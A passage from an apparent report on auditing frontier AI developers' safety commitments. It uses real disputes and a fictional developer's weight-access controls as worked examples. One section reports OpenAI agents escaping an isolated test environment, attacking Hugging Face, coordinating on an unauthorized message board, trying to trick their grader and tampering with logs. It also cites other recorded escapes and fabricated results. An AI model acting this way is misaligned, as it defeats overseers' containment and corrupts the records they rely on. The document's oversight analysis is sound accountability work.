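A company can also weaken a promise without changing its text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, along with the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required any model at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards and so breaking California law.

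OpenAI rejected this reading. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy and said the model had gone through its full testing and governance process. The company had explained its interpretation in the safety report published with the model.

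Gallagher objects that OpenAI's belief that the model lacked long-range autonomy rests on weak evidence, since OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no robust way to measure it. Gallagher also objects that two independent commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the framework's wording clear.

OpenAI deserves some credit for putting its interpretation in the safety report, where critics could find it. But because it published this clarification alongside the model it exempted, the clarification is hard to distinguish from an excuse. The best evidence that it was not an excuse would be an internal document containing the same interpretation, written before OpenAI had the model's test results. An auditor could ask for such a document, unlike the Midas Project. No independent body had the job of settling such disputes before a release.

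xAI's case turns on a number. A week after its August 2025 framework set the limit of 50 percent on the MASK honesty test, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. She replies that a model that acts on its own while writing software may pose more risk of loss of control, which is the risk the limit was meant to address. Unless the framework contained an exception for coding models, this looks like a plain breach, and the company's reason is unconvincing given its own account of why it measured lying.

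Comparing successive frameworks would not reveal either of these disputes. To catch a developer that narrows a promise by reinterpreting it, an auditor has to compare each release decision with the framework text in force that day.

### Late and missing work

One of the most detailed accounts of lapses comes from Anthropic's own review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 the company reported four shortfalls:

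- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
- It left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some evaluations.
- It didn't design the evaluations in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay, but the missing techniques deserve more attention, because a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. The company disclosed the omission and said it had begun tracking others like it.

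The company then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval forced teams to favor frequent testing over thorough testing. This may well be right, but a company that found its own deadline inconvenient would probably have acted the same way. Records of how much work went into evaluations before and after the change would help show whether the extra time made them better.

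Google's case is more contested. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially increases performance. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch.

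A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. Google's framework also doesn't commit the company to publishing its evaluation results, so the lack of a public report doesn't establish a breach. That depends on whether Google evaluated the right model before the release. An auditor could probably settle this in an afternoon with a few dated internal records.

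Some documents were late. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI published its complete version six months after its own deadline.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Evaluations can become obsolete even when staff run them on time. A model's failure on a test is fairly good evidence that it lacks an ability, but once every new model passes, the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Because of these results, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but they didn't prove that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial with human participants, but more powerful models appeared before such studies could finish.

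Tests of whether models could automate AI research have had the same problem. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for this ability, but wrote that confidently ruling out the ability was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Transformer's *Going in blind* found that evaluation methods in general weren't keeping up with new models. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in the article that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in".

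### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an environment the company had built to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities and had reduced their usual safeguards. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes the restrictions that were supposed to remain. Internet access was not enabled, and the agents, separate running copies of the models that each work on a task, were not supposed to communicate.

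On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, Fortune reported. On July 21 OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. According to Fortune, the company took a week to realize that its agents were behind the attack.

OpenAI then commissioned an outside review of part of the incident from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the review estimated about 700 agents had taken part, rather than the one or two previously assumed. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged around 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI had first said that two of its models carried out the attack. That may have been accurate, because one model can run as hundreds of agents, but it gave outsiders little idea of the scale.

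An inspection in June would probably have recorded the isolation as present and working. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models circumvented controls designed to keep them off the internet, so the company had controls and believed they worked. This looks mainly like obsolescence, where the threat that changed was the models themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) supports that reading, reporting that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

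The week's delay may be a separate failure. Isolation keeps a model in, while monitoring tells staff when it has got out, and a company with good monitoring should recognize its own agents sooner. Monitoring may have lapsed, or OpenAI may never have designed it for hundreds of agents working together. The difference matters for other safeguards too. At the invented rate of 10 megabytes per second used earlier to illustrate a bandwidth cap, someone could copy about six terabytes in a week. A cap that buys time is of little use if nobody notices the theft. (Theft of weights may trigger different alarms, so the July delay doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would detect it.)

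Greenblatt (2026), one of the reviewers, reports that during the incident the agents tried to trick the system that scored their test and to tamper with its logs. Auditors normally rely on logs as a record of what happened, so when the system under test may be able to alter them, the company needs a copy that the system can't reach.

The outside review was narrow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI decided that the incident covered July 7 to 13, so the team didn't look for earlier escapes. The reviewers studied what the agents did and how they reasoned, while OpenAI investigated the wider incident with the security company CrowdStrike. The reviewers stated that, apart from the cases marked in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing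 important to their conclusions, a useful assurance that many voluntary reviews lack.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed to matters that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed after both reports appeared on August 26. In July, it was still unclear whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. The founder of the Midas Project thought that, on a plain reading of the framework, they had. When Fortune asked OpenAI about this, the company did not answer directly and promised a technical report.

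OpenAI isn't the only developer with this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehavior by large developers' agents, including escapes from testing, fabricated results and actions that users hadn't wanted. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data. We can't calculate a failure rate from the 44 cases without knowing how many tests the developers ran, but they make it harder to treat the July escape as a one-off.

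### Measures that became stronger

Some voluntary measures have improved, but the evidence for this, like much of the evidence for decay, comes mainly from the companies. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. It deployed them in May 2025 and says it has worked to improve them since. Under the current policy, the company commits to keeping these protections at least as strong over time. According to Anthropic, some other developers have adopted similar classifiers.

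Anthropic strengthened its measures that May by bringing the safeguards into force, but it also narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that they were more likely to do so by getting around its safeguards than by using stolen weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it.

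OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, describes the first general-purpose model with mitigations for High cyber capability. OpenAI extended the approach it had developed for the coding model. The extension probably matters more than the original measure, because many more people use a general-purpose model. It doesn't settle the Midas Project's complaint, which was about safeguards against misalignment, because the new safeguards are meant to prevent misuse.

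Transparency has improved in some respects. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and these also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. GovAI's reviewers thought no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, although Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic also gave employees more ways to report possible violations. In July 2026 it began to require public notice when it redacts a risk report, but the same revision reduced the guaranteed readership of the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission.

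Outsiders can check at least one specific promise using public documents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it also reported meeting two goals from its new safety roadmap. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

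### Decay, revision or more scrutiny

Most of the documented weakening comes from deliberate revisions. Anthropic's managers dropped the pause pledge, and Google DeepMind chose "may" over "will". These changes reduce what outsiders can hold a company to, but they don't show that the company protects people less than before. The clearest evidence of weaker protection comes from measures becoming obsolete. Anthropic has admitted that its tests are less conclusive than they used to be, and OpenAI's isolation measures failed in practice.

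There is little public evidence that frontier developers have let their voluntary measures lapse, but this is not reassuring. Assessors regularly find missing controls at card companies because they inspect the companies from the inside. Nobody has published a comparable inspection of most safeguards at frontier developers, so staff could have stopped reviewing alerts or checking who has access to the weights without the public finding out.

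Greater scrutiny and a larger number of promises explain part of the apparent decline. In September 2023 Anthropic was the only company with such a framework, and by 2026 there were at least 12. More promises mean more opportunities to break one, even if companies are as careful as before. The Midas Project now tracks changes across several developers, and California law has given people a reason to treat a broken promise as a violation. A rising number of allegations is therefore weak evidence that conduct has worsened.

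Records inside the companies could settle many of the disputed cases:

| Case | Closest kind of decay | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Withdrawal of a promise | Security plans for future models before and after February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's vaguer wording | Dilution | Monitoring plans and meeting records under both versions |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Dilution by interpretation, if OpenAI's reading was new | Internal guidance written before the model's test results |
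| Grok Code Fast 1 | Dilution by interpretation, or a plain breach | The approval of the exception, with its date and reasons |
| Deep Think | Possible lapse | Evaluation dates and the exact model that users received |
| OpenAI's isolated test environment | Obsolescence, with a possible lapse in monitoring | Earlier break-out tests, July's alerts and staff responses to them |

Wang and colleagues released their scores, their reasons for each one and their search scripts, so another team could score the same companies on their latest documents without anyone's permission. That would show whether disclosure had improved or declined since 2024. To learn whether the safeguards themselves had improved or declined, the team would need access inside the companies to check them once and then again later.

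## Turning a promise into criteria an auditor can test

Suppose a frontier developer publishes the sentence "we maintain strong security" and hires an auditor to confirm it. The auditor could collect hundreds of documents and still be unable to decide, because the sentence doesn't specify what the company protects, from whom, or how much protection counts as strong. One auditor might pass the company because it has a capable security team, while another might fail it because a skilled intruder could still get in, and the sentence gives no basis for choosing between the two verdicts.

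Real frameworks have similar problems. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable," with no measurable condition. Companies also tend to promise to develop a safeguard without specifying what it will be. An auditor could confirm that promise at almost any company where someone is working on the problem.

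### What makes criteria suitable

Criteria are the statements against which an auditor judges a measure. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, usually called ISAE 3000, is a general international standard for this kind of work. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.) Before accepting a job, the auditor has to determine whether the criteria are suitable and whether the people who will rely on the report can see them. Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

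| Characteristic | Meaning | How an audit of weight security could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help the intended readers make decisions | The auditor counts hours of security training, which reveal little about whether the weights are safe |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably change those decisions | The auditor examines the main cluster and ignores the backup store |
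| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | The auditor has to decide whether security is "strong" |
| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | The auditor counts the attacks that the company blocked and leaves out those that succeeded |
| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the results | The report identifies systems only by internal code names |

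"Strong security" fails as a criterion mainly because it isn't reliable. ISAE 3000 rules it out, since "vague descriptions of expectations" can't serve as criteria. If the company won't replace the phrase, the auditor can't accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An auditor who discovers the problem partway through must consider withdrawing. An auditor who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

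The auditor can also accept a narrower job. If there are suitable criteria for access to model weights but not for the company's security as a whole, the auditor can examine access alone and make clear that the report covers nothing else. The risk is that the company could offer up only its best-run safeguard. ISAE 3000 suggests that auditors consider whether the company has more significant programs with worse results that it isn't reporting on.

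The five characteristics can also conflict. The criterion "two people approve each request" is more reliable than "access is appropriately limited" because anyone can count approvals. But it is less complete, since two people could meet it by approving every request unread. Under the standard, auditors use professional judgment to weigh the characteristics.

### Three ways to assess a framework

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess whether a company follows its safety framework. The cheapest is to list the commitments in the framework as written and grade the company on each one, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Readers can easily compare the grades with the published text.

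Turning a commitment into testable criteria works fairly well when the commitment is already specific. For example, a reviewer could compare two dates and establish that Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late. When a commitment is vague, the reviewer has to interpret it, and another reviewer may interpret it differently. Sometimes nobody can determine whether the company complied. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers flag such commitments so that the company can clarify them.

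Another option is to translate the framework into controls. The company, or a firm it hires, lists the outcomes each commitment depends on. It then finds or designs controls that should produce each outcome and puts them in place before the review. The reviewer tests a random sample of the controls for each outcome and reports any deviations and uncertainties, which gives staff a list of specific faults to fix.

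Turning a promise into controls is the weak point, because whoever chooses the controls largely decides what the promise means. A company could promise to limit access to its weights and then choose controls that cover only its newest model. It might pass every control while most of its staff could still access the weights of older but still dangerous models. Controls also cost money to design, and a rigid set can slow a company's response to new risks.

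The last option is to grade the maturity of the company's processes. The reviewer compares each process with a scale that typically runs from level 1, where staff improvise, to level 5, where the process performs as well as anyone knows how. The company complies if the process reaches a target level, often level 3. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities:

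1. The company does little or no forecasting.
2. It describes a process, repeats it regularly and makes some use of the results.
3. It describes the process fully, follows it consistently and fully integrates the forecasts into management decisions.
4. It also tracks the accuracy of its forecasts and updates them in response to new information.
5. Its forecasts are consistently as good as those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, and a reviewer can recalculate the scores.

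One such score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

where n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If a company gave four events an 80 percent chance each and three of them happened, its score would be (3 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 4, or 0.19.

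A reviewer can therefore check much of level 5 with arithmetic. Level 3, the usual target, depends on whether the company has "fully integrated" its forecasts into its decisions, which is almost as hard to judge as "strong security." A company can also reach a high level and still break its promise. For example, it might have a well-documented process for approving access that managers improve every year, while one engineer still has access that nobody approved.

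Maturity levels seem most useful for work where nobody can specify the correct result in advance, such as looking for unknown kinds of risk. Controls are the better choice for promises about access, deadlines or approvals. Homewood and colleagues also seem to lean towards controls. Of the three reviews they outline, the minimal one grades the framework as written, while the more ambitious and comprehensive ones use controls.

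### Auditing controls that no rule prescribes

Auditors already test controls that companies design for themselves. One widely used method is SOC 2, an examination of companies that provide services to other organizations, such as data storage. *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization*, a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, explains that the auditor examines the company's own description of its system and controls.

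The auditor uses two sets of criteria. The description criteria help determine whether the company has described its system properly. According to Secureframe's *What's New with SOC 2?*, the description includes the company's controls for the categories in the report and any significant incidents identified during the period. The trust services criteria help the auditor judge whether the controls are well designed and effective. Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that these criteria don't define the controls themselves. Two companies can therefore meet the same criterion in different ways.

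The written description would be valuable at a frontier developer. If the company had to list every system that holds model weights, an auditor could notice that the backup store was missing from the list before testing anything. SOC 2's five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy) could cover access to the weights, but they offer little help in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Companies also tend to advertise that they have passed while showing the full report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public doesn't learn which controls the auditor tested.

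The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) prescribes requirements and the tests that assessors use to check them. For most requirements it also states an objective, which a company can meet in its own way under the "customized approach". This option differs from the approved substitutes in Verizon's compliance data, which are for companies with a legitimate reason they can't meet a requirement as written.

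A company that takes the customized approach has to document its control, analyze the risk, test the control, monitor it and give the assessor the evidence. The council says the control must protect the data at least as well as the original requirement (Goodspeed, 2022, *PCI DSS v4.0*). The assessor has to devise a test, because no standard one exists for a control the company invented. An assessor who helped design the control may not test it or help devise the tests.

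The security firm usd describes one such assessment. Its client had to prevent unauthorized people from copying or moving card numbers through remote access software. The assessors studied the client's description of its controls, its risk analysis and evidence such as reports of simulated attacks. They then wrote tests tailored to the client's setup, examined each control and reported both the tests and the results. This is the firm's own account, so it shows how the method was applied but not how well the tests would have caught a weak control.

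The approach demands a lot from the company. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from the PCI Security Standards Council in June 2026, recommends it only for organizations with robust risk management and warns that incomplete documentation can leave an assessor unable to confirm that a control works. A frontier developer with thousands of employees could presumably meet those demands, but a small one might struggle.

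A more serious difference concerns who sets the goal:

| | SOC 2 | PCI DSS customized approach | Voluntary measure at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | AICPA, through its criteria | The PCI council | Usually the developer |
| Who designs the control? | The company | The company | The developer |
| Who devises the tests? | The auditor | The assessor | The auditor, within the access that the developer grants |

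A card company can choose an unusual method but can't choose an easier objective. A frontier developer can often choose both.

### A worked example: access to model weights

Larkfield, a fictional frontier developer, states in its safety framework: "Two people approve every grant of access to our model weights, and we review all access rights every quarter." This promise is far more specific than "strong security," but an auditor would still need answers to several questions before testing it.

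- *What counts as model weights?* Larkfield includes finished models, versions saved during training, fine-tuned versions and backups.
- *Who needs approval?* The rule covers employees, contractors and the accounts that programs use. PCI DSS deals with program accounts separately from people's accounts, and a company that forgot them could leave a large gap.
- *What is a grant?* Larkfield counts anything that lets someone newly read the weights, including adding a person to a group that already has access.
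- *Who may approve?* Both approvers must be on a published internal list, and neither may be the person asking for access.
- *When must they approve?* Both must do so before the access begins.
- *What is a review?* Someone decides whether each right is still necessary, and staff remove the unnecessary ones within five working days.
- *How long is a quarter?* No more than 92 days may pass between completed reviews.

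The last answer matters because reviews can fall in every calendar quarter and still be more than three months apart. Suppose Larkfield completed its 2025 reviews on January 15, April 14, July 20 and October 12. The company could say that it kept its promise because it completed one review each quarter, but 97 days passed between the April and July reviews. On the calendar reading, a company could even review access on January 1 and not again until June 30, 180 days later. PCI DSS prevents such gaps by defining "every three months" as at least four times a year, at intervals of no more than 90 to 92 days.

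Larkfield can now write an objective: no person or program can read the model weights without a current need that two authorized people have confirmed. Three controls support this objective, and each has an owner, the person accountable if the control stops working.

| Control | Owner | Records | What counts as a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve each grant before access begins | Head of access management | The request and its reason, both approvals with times, and the system's log of when access began | A grant with fewer than two valid approvals when access began |
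| Staff review every access right at least every 92 days | Head of security risk | The full list of rights taken from the system, the decision on each one, and the log of removals | A late review, a right missing from the list, or an unnecessary right still active after five working days |
| Staff keep an inventory of every place that holds weights | Head of model infrastructure | The dated inventory and the results of searches for unlisted copies | A copy of the weights that is missing from the inventory |

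Larkfield never promised an inventory of its weights, but an auditor would have to ask for one, because "every grant" and "all access rights" mean little unless the company knows where its weights are. The access team doesn't run the reviews, because it would be checking its own work. PCI DSS similarly recommends separating staff who administer access from those who administer audit functions.

The auditor should start with the system's log of grants, either all of them or a sample, and look for the two approvals behind each one. Starting with approved requests would probably make compliance look better than it is, because a grant that bypassed the process left no request.

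Larkfield must also decide what a deviation means for the overall result. Its promise includes the word "every," so one grant with a single approval breaks it, and the auditor should report that plainly. But if any deviation failed the whole measure, Larkfield would have the zero-deficiency policy that power companies complain about. The company therefore counts the objective as failed only if someone without two valid approvals could read the weights for more than 24 hours, or if the auditor finds weights in a place the inventory omits.

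The 24-hour limit needs a reason, or it would be as arbitrary as xAI's limit of 50 percent on lying. Suppose Larkfield has the one-terabyte weights and the cap of 10 megabytes per second from the earlier invented example. Copying the weights out would take about 28 hours, so a thief couldn't finish within the limit. The limit depends on the cap, so the auditor would have to test the cap too. If Larkfield raised the cap or released a smaller model, it would need to reconsider the limit.

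By these definitions, the overdue July review is a deviation, but the objective was still met if nobody had unapproved access in the meantime. Reporting both findings gives readers more information than a single "pass" or "fail."

Turning a promise into criteria can also weaken it. Larkfield's engineers might ask for an emergency rule that lets one person grant access at night and a colleague approve it the next morning. That may be sensible, because urgent repairs can't always wait. But the public promise has no such exception. Larkfield should either add the exception to its framework or let the auditor count each emergency grant as a deviation. If it puts the exception only in its internal criteria, it could pass the audit while breaking its public promise.

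### When a company writes criteria it is sure to meet

Larkfield could have avoided much of this trouble by promising less. If it had promised one approval and a yearly review, an auditor could have turned that into clear criteria and Larkfield could have passed easily. The criteria might have been reliable, neutral and easy to understand, but the weights would have been less safe.

ISAE 3000 offers some protection against this. Under the standard, criteria designed for a particular audit are unsuitable if they make the report misleading, and it is desirable for the people who will rely on the report, or whoever commissioned it, to acknowledge that the criteria suit the report's purpose. An audit is also more likely to have a rational purpose if the people relying on the report helped choose the criteria. A frontier developer could involve them by asking customers, government agencies and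 independent researchers to comment before the audit begins. But ISAE 3000 sets no minimum level of safety, and a report on a modest promise need not mislead anyone if it describes the promise accurately.

Three remedies make it harder for a company to benefit from easy criteria. The simplest is to freeze a dated version of the criteria before the audited period begins. Larkfield would give the auditor the exact promise, definitions and limits on, say, December 31, 2024, and the auditor would use that version for 2025. Larkfield couldn't then discover the late July review and decide in August that "quarterly" had always meant once per calendar quarter. A dated version like this might also have helped settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

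Some criteria have to stay confidential because they would help an attacker. Larkfield could still publish a cryptographic hash of the document that contains them, which is a short code computed from its text. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long document, but it would no longer match if anyone changed a single letter. An outsider who later saw the criteria could therefore confirm that they had not changed since the hash was published.

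Freezing the criteria shouldn't prevent a company from responding to a new threat. If Larkfield needs a different rule in July, it can adopt one, and the auditor can judge each half of the year by the rule in force at the time. ISAE 3000 also bars the auditor from agreeing to change the audit's own terms without a reasonable justification, and from ignoring evidence gathered before the change. Outside criteria need dates as well. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, reports that a draft revision would cut the trust services criteria from 61 to 50 and apply to audits beginning on or after December 31, 2027, if AICPA finalizes it.

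Dated versions help outsiders only if outsiders can learn what changed, so the company should also report every change in a log. A useful entry gives the old and new wording, the date, the reason, who approved the change, and whether the new rule is stricter or weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without such logs and explanations, outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate adjustment from a weaker commitment. California's rule on publishing material changes to frameworks could easily fail to cover a change to an internal definition, such as the length of a quarter.

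For the first period after a change, the auditor could also report results under both the old and new criteria. If Larkfield switched to reviews every six months and then carried out one on time, it would pass under the new criteria and fail under the old ones. Readers would see that the criteria had changed and that the company was now doing less. The extra work should be small, since the auditor can apply both sets of criteria to the same list of dates.

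Neither remedy helps if the criteria were too easy from the start, so an audit also needs outside criteria for adequacy. One source is other developers' promises, since a developer can hardly dismiss a safeguard as impractical when a competitor has committed to it. In SaferAI's study, a company that matched the best score any developer earned on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. But it would score only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk, so copying competitors would still leave large gaps there. The study also scored written commitments, which competitors may not be keeping.

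An auditor can also draw criteria from other fields. The four requirements that Stevens and colleagues proposed for voluntary security measures, for instance, could help an auditor judge whether Larkfield manages its controls properly. For access itself, PCI DSS requires that authorized staff approve privileges, though it doesn't specify two people, and that user accounts be reviewed at least every six months. Larkfield promises more on both points.

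That comparison favors Larkfield, but it doesn't settle whether the promise is adequate. Stolen model weights can't be canceled the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. An adequacy reviewer would have to ask who might want Larkfield's weights, what a thief could do with them, and whether two approvals would be much of an obstacle. The approvals may offer no protection against an outsider who has taken over the account of an employee who already has access.

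## Checking that a measure is in place and operating

Larkfield, the fictional developer, has given its auditor a dated set of criteria for 2025. In January 2026 the auditor has to find out whether two people approved every grant of access to the model weights, whether staff reviewed all access rights at least every 92 days, and whether the inventory of weights is complete. If the auditor only asks the head of access management, the answer to all three will probably be yes, and the auditor will have learned only what the company already claimed in public.

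The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, found in its 2019 inspections that some auditors had relied on what company staff told them without corroborating it, and some hadn't tested whether the company's data were accurate or complete (summarized in Protiviti, 2022). Those auditors worked under binding standards and knew that an inspector might check their files, whereas someone who audits a voluntary safety measure may have no binding standards to follow and no inspector checking their work.

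### Examine, interview and test

The US standards institute NIST publishes a widely used guide to this work, SP 800-53A. NIST (2022) describes it as a methodology for verifying that an organization has implemented its security and privacy controls and that they meet their objectives. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapt its procedures for organizations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government information. They define three methods:

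- *Examine*: review, inspect or analyze something, such as a policy, a log or a system's settings.
- *Interview*: discuss it with individuals or groups.
- *Test*: exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

Their procedure for privileged accounts, which give the holder special powers over a system, is close to Larkfield's case. The assessor determines whether the organization has defined who may hold such accounts, and then whether it restricts them to those people. The assessor can examine the list of accounts and the audit records, interview system administrators, and test the mechanisms that limit access.

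Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied." An assessor who couldn't get enough information to decide also records "other than satisfied." This rule suits voluntary measures because a company can't get a better result by withholding a record.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing companies' financial controls, ranks methods of testing a control from weakest to strongest evidence: asking, observing, inspecting documents and repeating the control independently. Asking alone is never sufficient. *AS 2201* also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than that it is. Fifty approved grants at Larkfield don't prove that every grant is approved, since a single unapproved one would disprove it.

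### The fieldwork in order

The auditor begins with the *inventory*, in which Larkfield lists 14 places that hold weights. The auditor has the storage systems list every very large file, then looks for weights missing from the inventory. This search should find a forgotten backup, but someone could hide a copy from it by splitting the copy into small files.

The auditor next does a *walkthrough*, following one grant of access from the request to the day access ends, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the person responsible what the procedure requires. The auditor should also ask about other situations, such as what happens if an approver is on vacation or an engineer needs access at two in the morning. At Larkfield, the auditor learns that administrators can add an account to a group directly, without opening a request. Nobody has broken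 a rule yet, but these direct additions are an obvious thing to check later.

The auditor then *inspects records*, comparing each request with its two approvals and with the time access began. *Interviews* work better after this, because the auditor can ask about particular oddities in the records. The auditor can also ask approvers what they look at before approving a request and when they last refused one. If an approver has never refused a request, the requests may all have been good, or the approver may not be reading them.

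*Observation* means watching staff do the work, such as processing a live request. It can reveal shortcuts that nobody wrote down, but people tend to be more careful when someone is watching, as the hospital workers with radio badges were. It is therefore weak evidence of how they work the rest of the year.

Finally, the auditor *repeats the control*. For the October access review, the auditor takes the same list of rights, decides independently which ones people still needed, and compares the results with the staff's decisions. The auditor can also request access to a dummy file with only one approval and check whether the system refuses. A refusal shows that the system enforced the rule that day, but not whether two approvals would stop a determined thief.

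### Four tiers of information

How much of this the auditor can do depends on what the company is willing to show. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What it can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers | Who is responsible and what the company intends | Little, since most of it is high-level documents |
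| Procedural | Process documents, approval emails, request tickets | That a process exists and what staff recorded in particular cases | Personal data, trade secrets and some details of models |
| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, meetings, internal messages | How people do the work, including habits nobody wrote down | Unwritten knowledge about security |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, tests of live systems, access to models | Whether the systems behave as the company claims | Information that could help someone steal or misuse a model |

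They outline a minimal review that uses only structural sources, a more ambitious one that adds procedural sources and staff interviews, and a comprehensive one that uses all four tiers. The minimal review would be nearly useless at Larkfield because it would show only that the company has a head of access management and perhaps that the board discussed the policy. To find out whether two people approved a grant before access began, the auditor needs the request ticket, which is procedural, and the system log, which is technical.

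However, the auditor doesn't need everything in the technical tier. They can check who can read the weights without having access to the weights themselves. That access would add a serious risk without providing any evidence about approvals.

### Deep access without a leak

A company has good reason to worry about showing an auditor its weak points. A list of everyone who can access a developer's weights, with notes on which controls failed, would be valuable to a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that originated with a third party. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach banking data at Capital One. The 247 incidents aren't a count of leaks by auditors, so they don't establish how risky audits are.

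Other sensitive industries reduce this risk by having auditors read the most sensitive documents in a room on the company's premises, with an escort, and check equipment in and out. The company logs which files they open. It can also vet the auditors much as it vets its own staff and divide the work so that each of them sees only what one task requires. At Larkfield, one auditor could compare approvals with account numbers while a colleague checks the storage locations, so that neither has all the information.

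Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. They also propose having an AI system summarize or analyze material for the auditor when it is too sensitive to share directly. This could work, but the auditor would depend on whoever set up the system. The auditor should at least choose the questions and compare a few summaries with the originals in the reading room.

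Logging what auditors read can also reveal what they suspect. A manager who sees that the auditors have opened every ticket from one weekend in March can warn the staff before the interviews. Larkfield should therefore have a small security group outside the audited teams hold the log, and managers shouldn't see it until the fieldwork is over.

All of this takes time, as does redacting documents. But the outside reviewers of OpenAI's July 2026 incident worked inside the company, so a frontier developer can arrange such access when it wants to.

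### How many grants to check

Larkfield's log lists 400 grants of access in 2025. Suppose the auditor wants to check only a sample of them and still be fairly sure that nearly all had two approvals.

Let p be the share of grants that lacked two approvals. A grant chosen at random has a 1 − p chance of being in order, so the chance that n such grants are all in order is

(1 − p)ⁿ
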